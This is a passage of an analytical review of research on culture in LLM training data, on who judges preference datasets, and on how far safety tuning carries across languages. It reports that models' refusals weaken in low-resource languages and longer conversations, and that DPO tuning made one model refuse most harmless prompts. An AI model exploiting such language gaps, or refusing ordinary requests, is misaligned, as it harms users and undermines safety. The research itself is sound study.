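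Those lower rates may be due mostly to text length rather than culture, since a long document has more room for a cultural reference than a one-line prompt. The tagger processed whole documents of up to 5,000 tokens from CulturaX but only the prompts from the post-training sets, on the assumption that a cultural prompt will get a cultural response.

This difference could be large. Suppose that a web page consists of eight passages, that each has the same 12% chance of being cultural as a Dolci prompt, and that one cultural passage is enough for the tagger to label the whole page cultural. If the passages are independent, the share of cultural pages is

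$$1-(1-0.12)^8\approx 64\%$$

which is almost exactly the figure for CulturaX. The real effect is probably smaller, because passages on one page tend to share a subject and a passing reference may not have been enough for the label. But the comparison can't show how much the cultural share really falls. Tagging passages from CulturaX cut to the length of a prompt would give a fairer answer.

Comparisons among the post-training sets don't have this problem, because the tagger read only prompts in all of them. The most useful comparison is with ShareLM, where about 24% of real conversations were cultural, twice the share in Dolci. Dolci therefore underrepresents culture even compared with what people already ask chatbots. ShareLM may itself understate interest in culture, because people in places that models serve badly may have given up asking.

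### More languages, more places

Sahu and colleagues tested what multilingual data add by adding each dataset's languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The number of places kept rising, while the overall share of cultural text levelled off.

The cultural share is an average, so adding pages in a new language doesn't change it if about the same proportion of them is cultural as in the existing set. A Finnish crawl and a Tamil crawl can both be full of recipes, local politics and product listings. The count of places can only rise or stay level as pages are added, because a single page about Finland adds Finland and no later page can remove it. That half of the result is therefore less informative than it looks. Translated maths problems add neither culture nor places. Aya has a high cultural share because people wrote its prompts themselves, often about their own surroundings. One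 prompt, for example, is a request to explain the Baisakh Purnima festival.

Within a language, one country often dominates. Of the Portuguese cultural documents in CulturaX that describe an identifiable place, 74.1% describe Brazil and 10.7% describe Portugal. The United States, Spain and France come next, ahead of Angola and Mozambique, where Portuguese is an official language. Of the Amharic documents, 73.4% describe Ethiopia. Most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil and most Amharic speakers live in Ethiopia, so the high shares for these countries don't by themselves show that the data is distorted. The low ranking of Angola and Mozambique is better evidence of distortion.

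The ranking of countries across languages is less reliable, because Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents and about 10,000 in each other language, whatever its size. They found that India comes first in both CulturaX and Dolci, and that only one South American and one African country are among CulturaX's top 50 places. India has many languages, and each added up to 10,000 documents to the sample. Most of South America speaks Spanish or Portuguese, so it shared about 20,000 documents with Spain, Portugal and Mexico. The sample would have favoured India even if the web covered India and South America equally well.

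The even sampling also means that 65% isn't the cultural share of a model's pretraining data. The multilingual part of the trillion-parameter model's corpus, which comes mainly from collections such as CulturaX, is only 4% of the total. If 65% of that part were cultural, that text would make up 2.6% of the corpus. The English and Chinese parts also contain cultural text, but nobody has published a count for the mixture used to train an actual model.

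### Can the tagger recognise culture?

In a small human check, three native speakers per language labelled 100 prompts in English, Hindi, Arabic, French, Korean and two forms of Chinese. Sahu and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On culture, alpha between the tagger and the annotators' majority label was 0.61 in Hindi and 0.51 in Korean, but 0.27 in English and 0.11 in traditional Chinese.

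People didn't agree with each other much better, with values from 0.24 to 0.57. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, for instance when one person chose "knowledge" and another "general culture", since both count towards the cultural share. Agreement on place was much higher, at 0.85 or above for every language except Korean (0.49). But these values only cover whether a prompt referred to a place, not whether the tagger named the right country.

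All the prompts in this check came from Aya, where most items are cultural. The check is therefore little evidence of how often the tagger misses cultural content, or tags it where there is none, in a web page or a maths problem. In another check, the tagger gave the expected label to between 68 and 100% of prompts from four cultural benchmarks. This was an easier test, because the tagging instructions included examples from those benchmarks.

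Tagging errors alone don't have to undermine a comparison. Suppose that the tagger recognises a fraction $t$ of cultural items and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the others. If the true cultural share is $s$, the measured share is $ts+f(1-s)$, and for two datasets the difference is

$$\hat s_1-\hat s_2=(t-f)(s_1-s_2)$$

Errors that are equally common in both datasets make the measured gap smaller than the true one, since $t-f$ can't exceed 1. If the error rates differ between datasets, they can create a gap where there is none, and web pages and prompts differ enough to make this a real worry.

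A more basic problem is how broad the label "cultural" is. One Dolci item asks for a Brazilian Portuguese translation of a line about a knight and a "Crescent King", and it is tagged as general culture located in Brazil. The tagger labelled 95% of translation requests as cultural, and these make up about 28% of all cultural items in Dolci, UltraFeedback, OpenThoughts and ShareLM combined. Sahu and colleagues also report that knowledge and general culture are the largest cultural categories in every dataset, which leaves less for preference and dynamics, where most values would appear.

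The label also misses many prompts whose responses teach values. Suppose someone asks in Indonesian how to handle a brother who won't repay a loan. Under the tagging instructions, a prompt isn't cultural just because of its language, so this one could easily be tagged "no culture", even though answering it requires some view of what brothers owe each other. The four datasets contain about 306,000 requests for practical advice, and the tagger found no culture in 81% of them. If the responses consistently recommend setting boundaries, they may shape a model's default values more than any question about festivals does. To detect this, researchers would have to read the responses rather than count cultural prompts.

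The safest conclusion from the audit is that the standard post-training sets contain little explicit culture, mostly of the factual kind, and that developers could include much more. The tagger read only prompts in both OpenThoughts and Aya, and tagging errors could not plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 68%. The share probably falls after pretraining, if only because developers add so much maths and code, but the drop from 65% to 12% doesn't reliably measure how far. The data give the pipeline claim some support, but they don't show a steady narrowing at every stage.

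### What never becomes text

Every count so far starts from documents, so none of them measures how much of a culture was never written down. Al Ghussin and colleagues counted 546 pages for Chichewa in Malawi, but they had no total to compare them with. Millions of people bring up children, arrange marriages and settle debts in Chichewa, whether or not anyone publishes a page about how they do so. Al Ghussin and colleagues list tacit knowledge, norms of interaction and variation within a community among the things their labels can't fully capture.

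Some cultural knowledge exists only in speech, such as the proverb a grandfather quotes to end an argument, or only in practice. A guest may learn when to refuse food and when to accept it by watching others, and might struggle to state the rule. Even a written account of the rule may leave out the tone of voice or the pause that makes a refusal polite.

Asking users can at least reveal that an AI system doesn't suit them. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 52% of the 385 whose answers could be classified reported cultural or linguistic problems. That figure includes trouble with accents and with mixing languages, so it doesn't show how many users found their values missing. To identify the missing values, researchers would have to ask people what a good answer would have been, and in many communities nobody has done so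 yet.

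## Whose judgments are in the preference datasets?

Developers build preference datasets by asking people which answers are good. They have mostly asked small groups, in English, and the judges can only choose among answers that a model has already written. That limit on the available answers matters at least as much as the judges' nationality.

### The first judges

OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, on rankings by about 40 contractors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reprints a voluntary survey of them in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. On an OpenAI summarising project two years before InstructGPT, 45% of the labellers were American and 30% Filipino, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). So a shortage of non-American judges can't be the whole reason chatbots give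 American advice.

But the contractors had little room to apply their own values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses. They worked from detailed instructions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. At least 96% of the data was in English, and only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment. A Bangladeshi contractor with firm views on what a son owes his father might almost never have had a reason to apply them. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information about the labellers for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work.

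*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which came mostly from crowdworkers in the United States. They chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two responses or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It had also tried an international pool of workers, but judged their data to be of considerably lower quality after spot-checks. It decided which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, which probably favours fluent writers of English. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of comparisons, when coin flips would give 50%.

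### Wider recruitment

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to record disagreement. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork platform Prolific and asked each to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers did not tell participants what a good answer was, and they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

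But all 1,500 spoke English, so the Javanese farmer could have taken part only if he did too. Kirk and colleagues included samples matched to the census for the United States and the United Kingdom, the only countries where Prolific could supply them, and acknowledge that this tilts the dataset towards two countries that AI research already over-represents. In *PLURAL* (2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues report that those two countries supplied over 40% of PRISM's participants, and that over 65% of all participants were white. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) lists seven countries from which PRISM yielded many preference pairs, and none of them is in South, East or Southeast Asia.

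PLURAL (July 2026) avoids recruiting participants by starting from an existing survey. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and uses nationally representative samples. They gave language models each respondent's demographic profile and answers, and had the models write realistic dilemmas, each with one response the person should prefer and one they should not. This produced about 500,000 items, all in English. The generated responses preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated responses, compared with 20% by chance.

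The respondents never saw these dilemmas, however. Someone may have told an interviewer that family is very important, but a language model decided what that implies when two brothers fall out. The priorities in PLURAL therefore come from people, but a model infers the conduct that follows from them, and models did worst on conduct in Barkin's and Arif's tests.

The other recent dataset is Community Alignment, released from Meta by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They know of only one earlier open dataset of human preferences in several languages, OpenAssistant, which they describe as predominantly English and Spanish.

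| Dataset | Who judged | Language |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, many of them Filipino or Bangladeshi | At least 96% English |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 115 crowdworkers, mostly in the US | English |
| OpenAssistant | People, but not a representative sample | Mostly English and Spanish |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Mostly English |
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries | 99% English |
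| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 66% French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi |
| PLURAL | Language models, working from 2,000 people's survey answers | English |

### How narrow the models' answers are

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues checked whether models' answers differ enough for people to express their values by choosing among them. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and prepared four short responses to each. One was Llama-3.3-70B's default answer, and they selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. YouGov, a polling company, recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts in a local language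 and picked a favourite response to each.

Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritise individual autonomy. A choice scored 0 at the traditional or survival end, 0.5 in the middle and 1 at the other end. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it.

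People's positions varied widely within every country and centred roughly on the middle. Then 21 language models gave open-ended answers to the same prompts in English, and a GPT-4o judge placed each answer on the same scale. Almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive corner. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of people matched or exceeded the models' lowest scores on both dimensions.

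That figure needs some care because, if the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each person's position on a dimension rests on about seven choices, while a model's rests on about 21. A person who picked at random among the three prepared responses would be more than 0.2 from the middle a quarter of the time, so some of the spread among people is noise, though noise wouldn't put all 21 models in the same corner. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which may make people look further from the models than they are.

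Answers clustered less in that corner in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and survival answers. The survey also did not find five distinct national outlooks. On these everyday prompts, the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries, while people within each country varied a great deal. Hiring judges from more countries would therefore not be enough to capture the disagreement, since an Indian judge may hold very different views from other Indians.

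### Choosing among four versions of the same answer

The narrowness of the answers limits what any judge can express. Suppose that Barkin's friend asks about his family dispute and a model offers four responses:

- A: Tell your brother calmly what you will and won't accept.
- B: Set clear limits and explain them kindly.
- C: Decide what you need, then tell him where the line is.
- D: Write him a letter that sets out your boundaries.

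Let a judge's satisfaction with a response $y$ be

$$u(y)=q(y)+w\,m(y)$$

where $q$ is how clear and tactful the response is, $m$ is 1 if it suggests a mediator and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is how much the judge wants one. When the judge compares A with D, what counts is the difference:

$$u(A)-u(D)=q(A)-q(D)+w\,\big(m(A)-m(D)\big)$$

Neither response suggests a mediator, so the last term is zero and $w$ drops out. If A scores 0.8 points higher than D for clarity and tact, the logistic preference formula predicts that 69% of judges will choose A, however much they care about mediation. $w$ also drops out for every other pair in the set, so even a million judges would give a very precise estimate of $q$ but no information about $w$. Letting them answer "none of these" would show that they were dissatisfied but not what they wanted.

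If we replace D with "Ask your uncle to speak to both of you", and this response is no clearer or more tactful than D was, a judge who doesn't care about mediation picks it over A 31% of the time. A judge for whom a mediator is worth three points picks it 90% of the time. Changing one response makes the difference between these two judges visible in the dataset.

Such a response seldom appears on its own. Developers usually draw the candidates independently from one or more models, using a setting called temperature to control how random the choice of each token is. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a set of four independently drawn answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average, and a survival one 30% of the time. If every draw had the same chance $p$ of being traditional, then $1-(1-p)^4=0.15$, so $p$ is about 4%. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more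 varied wording need not mean more varied values. One would expect candidates drawn this way to show the small value gap between chosen and rejected responses that Bhatia and colleagues measured in standard datasets.

### Making the candidates differ

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. Instead of asking a model for an answer four times, they prompted it once for four responses "that represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. Four independent draws would each need about a 20% chance of producing a traditional answer to reach 60%.

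They then tested whether the wider choice helps a model learn. GPT-4o acted as a judge that always favours one value, such as tradition, when choosing between responses to PRISM's opening prompts. They used its choices to adapt two Llama models by prompting, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and measured how often the adapted model beat the original at expressing the value. When the candidates came from independent sampling, the fine-tuned models won little more than half the time, even with PRISM's original responses from 21 different models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won about 70 to 90% of the time. These win rates reflect GPT-4o's judgments, since it both chose the training labels and scored the results. The comparison between sampling methods is still fair, because the same judge scored all of them.

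Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons. Each first set of responses had three negatively correlated responses and one default Llama response. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM and the Anthropic data have one judge per prompt, so neither directly shows how people split over the same set of answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the narrowness to models' default behaviour rather than a lack of knowledge, and their results support that for broad values such as tradition. But if a model never learned a Minangkabau way of settling a quarrel, asking it for diverse values can't bring one out. It may produce an outsider's caricature, which local judges would then have to accept or reject. For values like that, people have to write some of the candidate responses. In a pilot study, about 200 participants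 in each country wrote their own preferred responses to four prompts, but the researchers used the results only to decide which value dimensions to study.

### What pooling does to a minority

Even if the right answers are on offer, developers usually train one reward model on everybody's choices. Suppose that 70% of judges always prefer advice to set boundaries and 30% always prefer advice to find a mediator, and that nothing in the prompt shows which group the user belongs to. The reward model then fits the overall rate, which requires a lead $\Delta$ for boundaries such that

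$$\sigma(\Delta)=0.7,\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

The reward model can't distinguish two groups with settled and opposite views, split 70 to 30, from a single mildly undecided group in which every judge is 70% sure, because both give the preferred response the same lead.

Preference tuning then multiplies the odds of boundary advice by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the starting model gave each kind of advice half the time, the ideal results for three penalty weights are:

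| Penalty β | Boundary advice | Mediation advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

With the light penalty, the model gives the advice preferred by three in ten judges only about once in 4,800 answers. Optimising against a single score turns the majority's modest lead among judges into near-unanimity in the answers, although the majority is no larger or more certain than before.

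Pooling also usually discards the strength of a preference. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly crowdworkers felt, but the company only dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally. Suppose that the 70% rate boundary advice at 60 and mediation at 55, while the 30% rate boundaries at 20 and mediation at 90. Counting choices favours boundaries, but averaging the ratings favours mediation, by 65.5 to 48. PRISM's slider ratings can be averaged in this way, although Kirk and colleagues warn that one person's 90 may not mean the same as another's.

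Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a sample of participants chooses one model for everybody. In the American sample, the model that 100 white participants chose tended to serve the population as a whole slightly better than the model that 100 representative participants chose, but it served non-white people worse. Even the most popular model came first only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others.

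Separating the groups avoids much of this, because a reward model can learn to score the same advice differently for each group if the prompt names the user's country or the groups write in different languages. The loss is worst when people with different values send the same English prompt, as PRISM's participants often did. In one cluster of prompts asking whether God exists, seven of the people who wrote them were religious and seven were not.

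### Can an AI judge stand in for local people?

UltraFeedback collected responses from several models and used GPT-4 as the only judge, which is much cheaper than paying people. If this method worked for any population, a developer could ask a model to choose as a panel in Yogyakarta would.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, doubt that models already aligned to one set of preferences can judge responses well for other populations. They ran preferred and rejected responses through small models and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. On standard datasets, the average activations for the two kinds of response were distinct in base models and up to 40% further apart after tuning. On PRISM, with participants grouped by location and age, the averages were also distinct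 in the base model, but tuning brought them much closer together or removed the difference. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases this difference for preferences unlike those the model was tuned on.

That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because distances between averages don't show how well a model can tell individual responses apart. On the standard datasets, tuning increased the distance, but the accuracy of a simple classifier using the activations usually changed by less than three percentage points. A smaller distance on PRISM might matter just as little, and Galatolo and Beloucif did not test the tuned models' verdicts there.

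They did test verdicts elsewhere. Their largest model, Qwen 3 14B, agreed 71% of the time with UltraFeedback's labels, which come from GPT-4, but only 47% of the time with the human labels in the Anthropic data, slightly worse than a coin flip. Those human labels are noisy, but a classifier trained on 500 of them reached 58 to 62%, so they contain a pattern that the AI judge missed. Cultural distance can't explain the failure, because the labels came mostly from American crowdworkers. This poor result on American preferences makes the model an unpromising substitute for Indonesian annotators.

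AI judges do better when told what to look for. Zhang and colleagues' GPT-4o judge identified which of two prepared responses was closer to a named value 80 to 91% of the time, including in Hindi. Applying a stated standard is easier than working out what standard a community holds. PLURAL also separates these tasks, taking the standard from survey answers. But the judge has to understand the standard. A model that treats *malu* as private embarrassment would misapply "respect malu" across thousands of judgments.

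Galatolo and Beloucif propose extending a small number of human judgments with a classifier trained on the model's activations. They train the classifier on up to 500 human-labelled pairs, use it to label about 50,000 more, and tune a model on the result. With DPO on the Anthropic data, this beat tuning directly on the same 500 human labels in four of five models. The advantage disappeared once the direct method had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so the classifier is mainly useful where even 1,000 labels can't be collected.

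A trial on PRISM used 500 labels from participants in Africa aged 18 to 24. In six of eight set-ups, the tuned models' answers were closer to the ones this group had preferred than were the answers of models tuned directly on all the group's labels. The trial measured closeness by text similarity, and no young Africans judged the results.

A panel of 25 people in Yogyakarta could produce 500 labels by making 20 choices each. That is affordable, but the classifier would then apply their preferences to the responses in the large unlabelled collection. If the usual models wrote those responses, most of the 50,000 pairs would again offer two ways of setting a boundary.

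## How well do safety data and safety training cover languages other than English?

Like preference tuning, safety tuning relies mostly on English examples. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 open safety datasets were entirely in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yong and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a growing gap between English and other languages in safety research.

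Refusals may need less local data than family advice does. The right answer to a request for help with fraud is much the same in Hausa as in English, so a developer might be able to teach refusal once, in English. Experiments mostly support this, but the approach fails for harms that a model doesn't recognise in the other language. The datasets that could show how often this happens contain less evidence than they appear to.

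### What "multilingual coverage" contains

In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 safety resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent low-, medium- and high-resource languages. They assessed each language within a dataset as a separate "slice", which gave 25 slices. For each slice they filled in 31 fields, such as who wrote the items, who labelled them, how well the labellers agreed and whether a developer can download the data. They checked the answers against the dataset's paper, then its repository, then the released files.

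Dataset releases often contained less data than described. The paper on TukaBench, a safety test for African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the release has 300. NaijaOffens is described as having 17,150 annotated tweets, but the folder meant to hold them doesn't exist. Onuoha and colleagues say they dropped NaijaOffens, but their count of seven Hausa slices still includes it, so a developer could obtain at most six.

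Swahili has more slices, with ten, but four of its datasets draw on the same pool of tweets, which different teams relabelled for different purposes. The largest of them, with 101,014 items, merges three existing collections. Tests built from two of these datasets are therefore not independent.

Only six of the 25 slices come with a figure for how much human labellers agreed in that language. On the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the figures run from 0.13 to 0.75. The lowest comes from one of the most careful projects, which recruited local fact-checkers in Kenya to sort passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that these categories, which the project designed for comparing countries, don't match distinctions made in the labellers' own community.

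The table shows where they found text that people originally wrote in the language ("native") and where they found only translations or machine-written items. "Adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
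| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Native | Translated |

Neither Hausa nor Swahili has any native data on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa has no self-harm data of any kind. People often raise these subjects indirectly. A Hausa speaker in despair might use a euphemism that no translated English prompt would contain, and a model trained only on the translated wording could miss it and answer as if nothing were wrong. The size of a language doesn't fully explain the gaps, because French has no native data on misinformation, while Swahili has some that researchers collected around an election.

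"None" means none that the team found. They searched by following citations and think they probably missed some datasets. Only one person assessed each slice. The team looked only at published data, and the large developers may hold more.

They are less convincing when they connect the gaps to models' behaviour. They report that recent models mostly handle single harmful requests in African languages safely, but gave harmful answers in roughly 42 to 71% of tests with longer conversations. They link this to the lack of native conversations in the data. But they also report comparable rates in English, so a shortage of Hausa and Swahili data can't explain the weakness.

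### Translated harms and local ones

*All Languages Matter* introduced XSafety, a 2023 test with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Most of the prompts came from a Chinese collection, which was run through Google Translate and corrected by professional translators. The test uses translations so that researchers can compare a model's responses to the same request across languages. Natively written prompts would cover what people in one place actually ask, but they would have no exact counterparts elsewhere.

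To make the test fit every country, they first deleted the prompts tied to China. One was a question about how to raise the "overall quality" of people who move to Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou so as to reduce crime. The question is based on a prejudice against migrants, so a safety test for Chinese users ought to include it. A test that has to work in ten languages will tend to cover only harms common to speakers of all ten.

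Lemofouet and colleagues (2025) give a Hausa example of a local harm, in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, recommended toxic local products as if they were safe for people. An English safety dataset would be unlikely to mention these products, so translating it into Hausa wouldn't help. Teaching the model that the products are toxic would help more than giving it practice in refusing.

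Prompts that do get translated can also be translated badly. One project that Onuoha and colleagues examined used the same steps to translate data into Hausa and Swahili, then scored the translations automatically, with 70 as the pass mark. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the project released both. Hausa conversations scored 93.3, so the problem seems to be translating formal documents into Hausa rather than Hausa in general. One native speaker per language checked 20 pairs, which is a very small sample.

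Translated data can still be useful. In a Hindi study that Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed, 40,000 carefully translated and filtered preference examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study they reviewed, translating a message into English and then checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But in Singapore, careless translations made a moderation classifier worse.

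Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, built 25,000 training examples from local forum posts written in Singlish, Singapore's English creole. Half were harmless and half unsafe. GPT-4o wrote refusals for the unsafe prompts using a list of harmful Singlish terms. The team then tuned SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages, with different methods, including Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs.

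| Model | Toxic answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The paper's summary gives a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The last row adds up to more than 100% on the unsafe prompts, so at least 8% of the answers counted both as refusals and as toxic. Perhaps the toxicity detector flagged slurs repeated in the refusals. DPO did badly on harmless prompts because its training pairs used only unsafe prompts, for which a refusal was always the better answer. Lim and colleagues compared training methods, so their results don't show how much the native text contributed.

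### Does safety learned in English carry over?

Early evidence showed that models were less safe in other languages than in English. On the XSafety benchmark, the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of English prompts and 37.4% of Bengali ones. Averaged over four models, the rate was 8.0% in English and 22.9% in the other languages. Google Translate put the answers into English, ChatGPT judged them, and human checkers agreed with 88.5% of its verdicts. This method is too rough to make the 1.0% figure reliable, but the 36-point gap between English and Bengali is much larger than the judge's overall error rate.

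ChatGPT could still apply some of its English safety training in the other languages. Telling it to think in English before answering in the user's language reduced unsafe answers to non-English prompts by 42%.

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried safety tuning in languages other than English. Lim and colleagues report that the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a machine-translated version of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this mainly improved safety in languages that the model had seen often in pretraining. The result suggests that safety tuning achieves less in languages with little pretraining data. But machine translation is also worse in those languages, and poor training examples would have produced the same pattern.

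Krasnodębska and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 12 European languages. They used DPO to retrain two sizes of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests after other people had disabled the models' refusals. Each language had 2,889 training pairs, made up of a refusal and a harmful answer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the tuned models complied with. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

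| Languages in the tuning data | 8B model, larger languages | 8B model, smaller languages | 70B model, larger languages | 70B model, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |

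Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only tuning is not enough. This is fair for the 70B model, which still complied with 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian after English-only tuning, compared with 1.5% after tuning on all twelve languages. Even so, English examples alone removed 87% of that model's failures in the six smaller languages. For the 8B model, they write that the balanced mix of all twelve languages did best, but their table shows that it did worst overall and that English-only tuning did much better in the smaller languages.

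The twelve-language mix had twelve times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage in the 70B model may come from volume. Meta had also safety-tuned both models before anyone disabled their refusals, so the new training may have restored refusals the models had already learned instead of teaching them to refuse from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge which developers suppress after pretraining comes back quickly, and the same may be true of refusals.

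The measure misses two kinds of failure. First, it counts a refusal as a success even if the model answers a Slovak question in English. After English-only tuning, the 8B model answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Second, the measure doesn't cover harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model refuses them. This is a concern because every preferred response in the training data was a refusal, as in the Singlish run, where DPO made the model refuse 69.4% of harmless prompts.

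Safety training transferred better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. The 8B model tuned only on English complied with 6.2% of harmful Latvian requests, while the one tuned only on Latvian complied with 35.0% of harmful English requests. A developer who can afford only one language would therefore do better to choose English, which helps explain why safety data are mostly English.

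### Why refusals transfer, and where transfer stops

A multilingual model shares concepts across languages, so text about fraud in English and in Polish tends to activate similar directions in its internal space. If English tuning trains the model to refuse when it detects fraud, the refusal is tied to the concept as well as to the English words, so it should also apply in Polish. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that refusal itself follows much the same internal direction in different languages.

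It helps to split a refusal into two steps. Leaving aside refusals that happen for other reasons,

$$P(\text{refuse})=P(\text{recognise})\times P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{recognise})$$

Safety tuning in English can make a model more likely, in every language, to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. Suppose the model refuses 98% of the requests it recognises as harmful, and that it recognises 95% of harmful requests in English but only 60% in Hausa. It would then refuse 93% of harmful requests in English and 59% in Hausa, and further English tuning could not raise the Hausa figure above 60%.

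A model's ability to recognize harm in a given language depends largely on pretraining. Lemofouet and colleagues report that most studies attribute the loss of safety across languages to uneven pretraining. Tokenizers also tend to split words in languages with complex grammar or rarely used scripts into many small tokens, which makes their meaning harder to learn. When the harm is local, improving a model's general Hausa may not be enough, because its training data also needs to cover the specific product or slur involved.

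A model can evidently be very good at refusing harmful requests and still fail to recognise a local danger. The open model gpt-oss-20b was the safest that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested. It complied with no more than 2% of harmful requests in any of the 12 languages, almost always refusing with the same English sentence. It is also the model that recommended toxic products in Hausa. The Hausa study gives examples but no failure rate, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

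This division also fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that a shallow change to a model can reproduce its refusals. The pipeline claim is therefore weaker for refusing familiar harms than for family advice, since English safety data can substitute for much of what is missing. English data also reflect a particular idea of what counts as harm, and Onuoha and colleagues note that translated datasets take all their categories from English ones.

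### Separating weak safety from a bad translation

If a model gives more unsafe answers in Swahili than in English, its safety training may not have carried over, it may have misunderstood the prompts, or the translation may have changed the prompts' meaning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each, which produced 1.9 million responses. They used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each response was safe.

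They analysed the results with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that a student who happens to get hard questions doesn't look weak. Here the models are the students and the prompts are the questions. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

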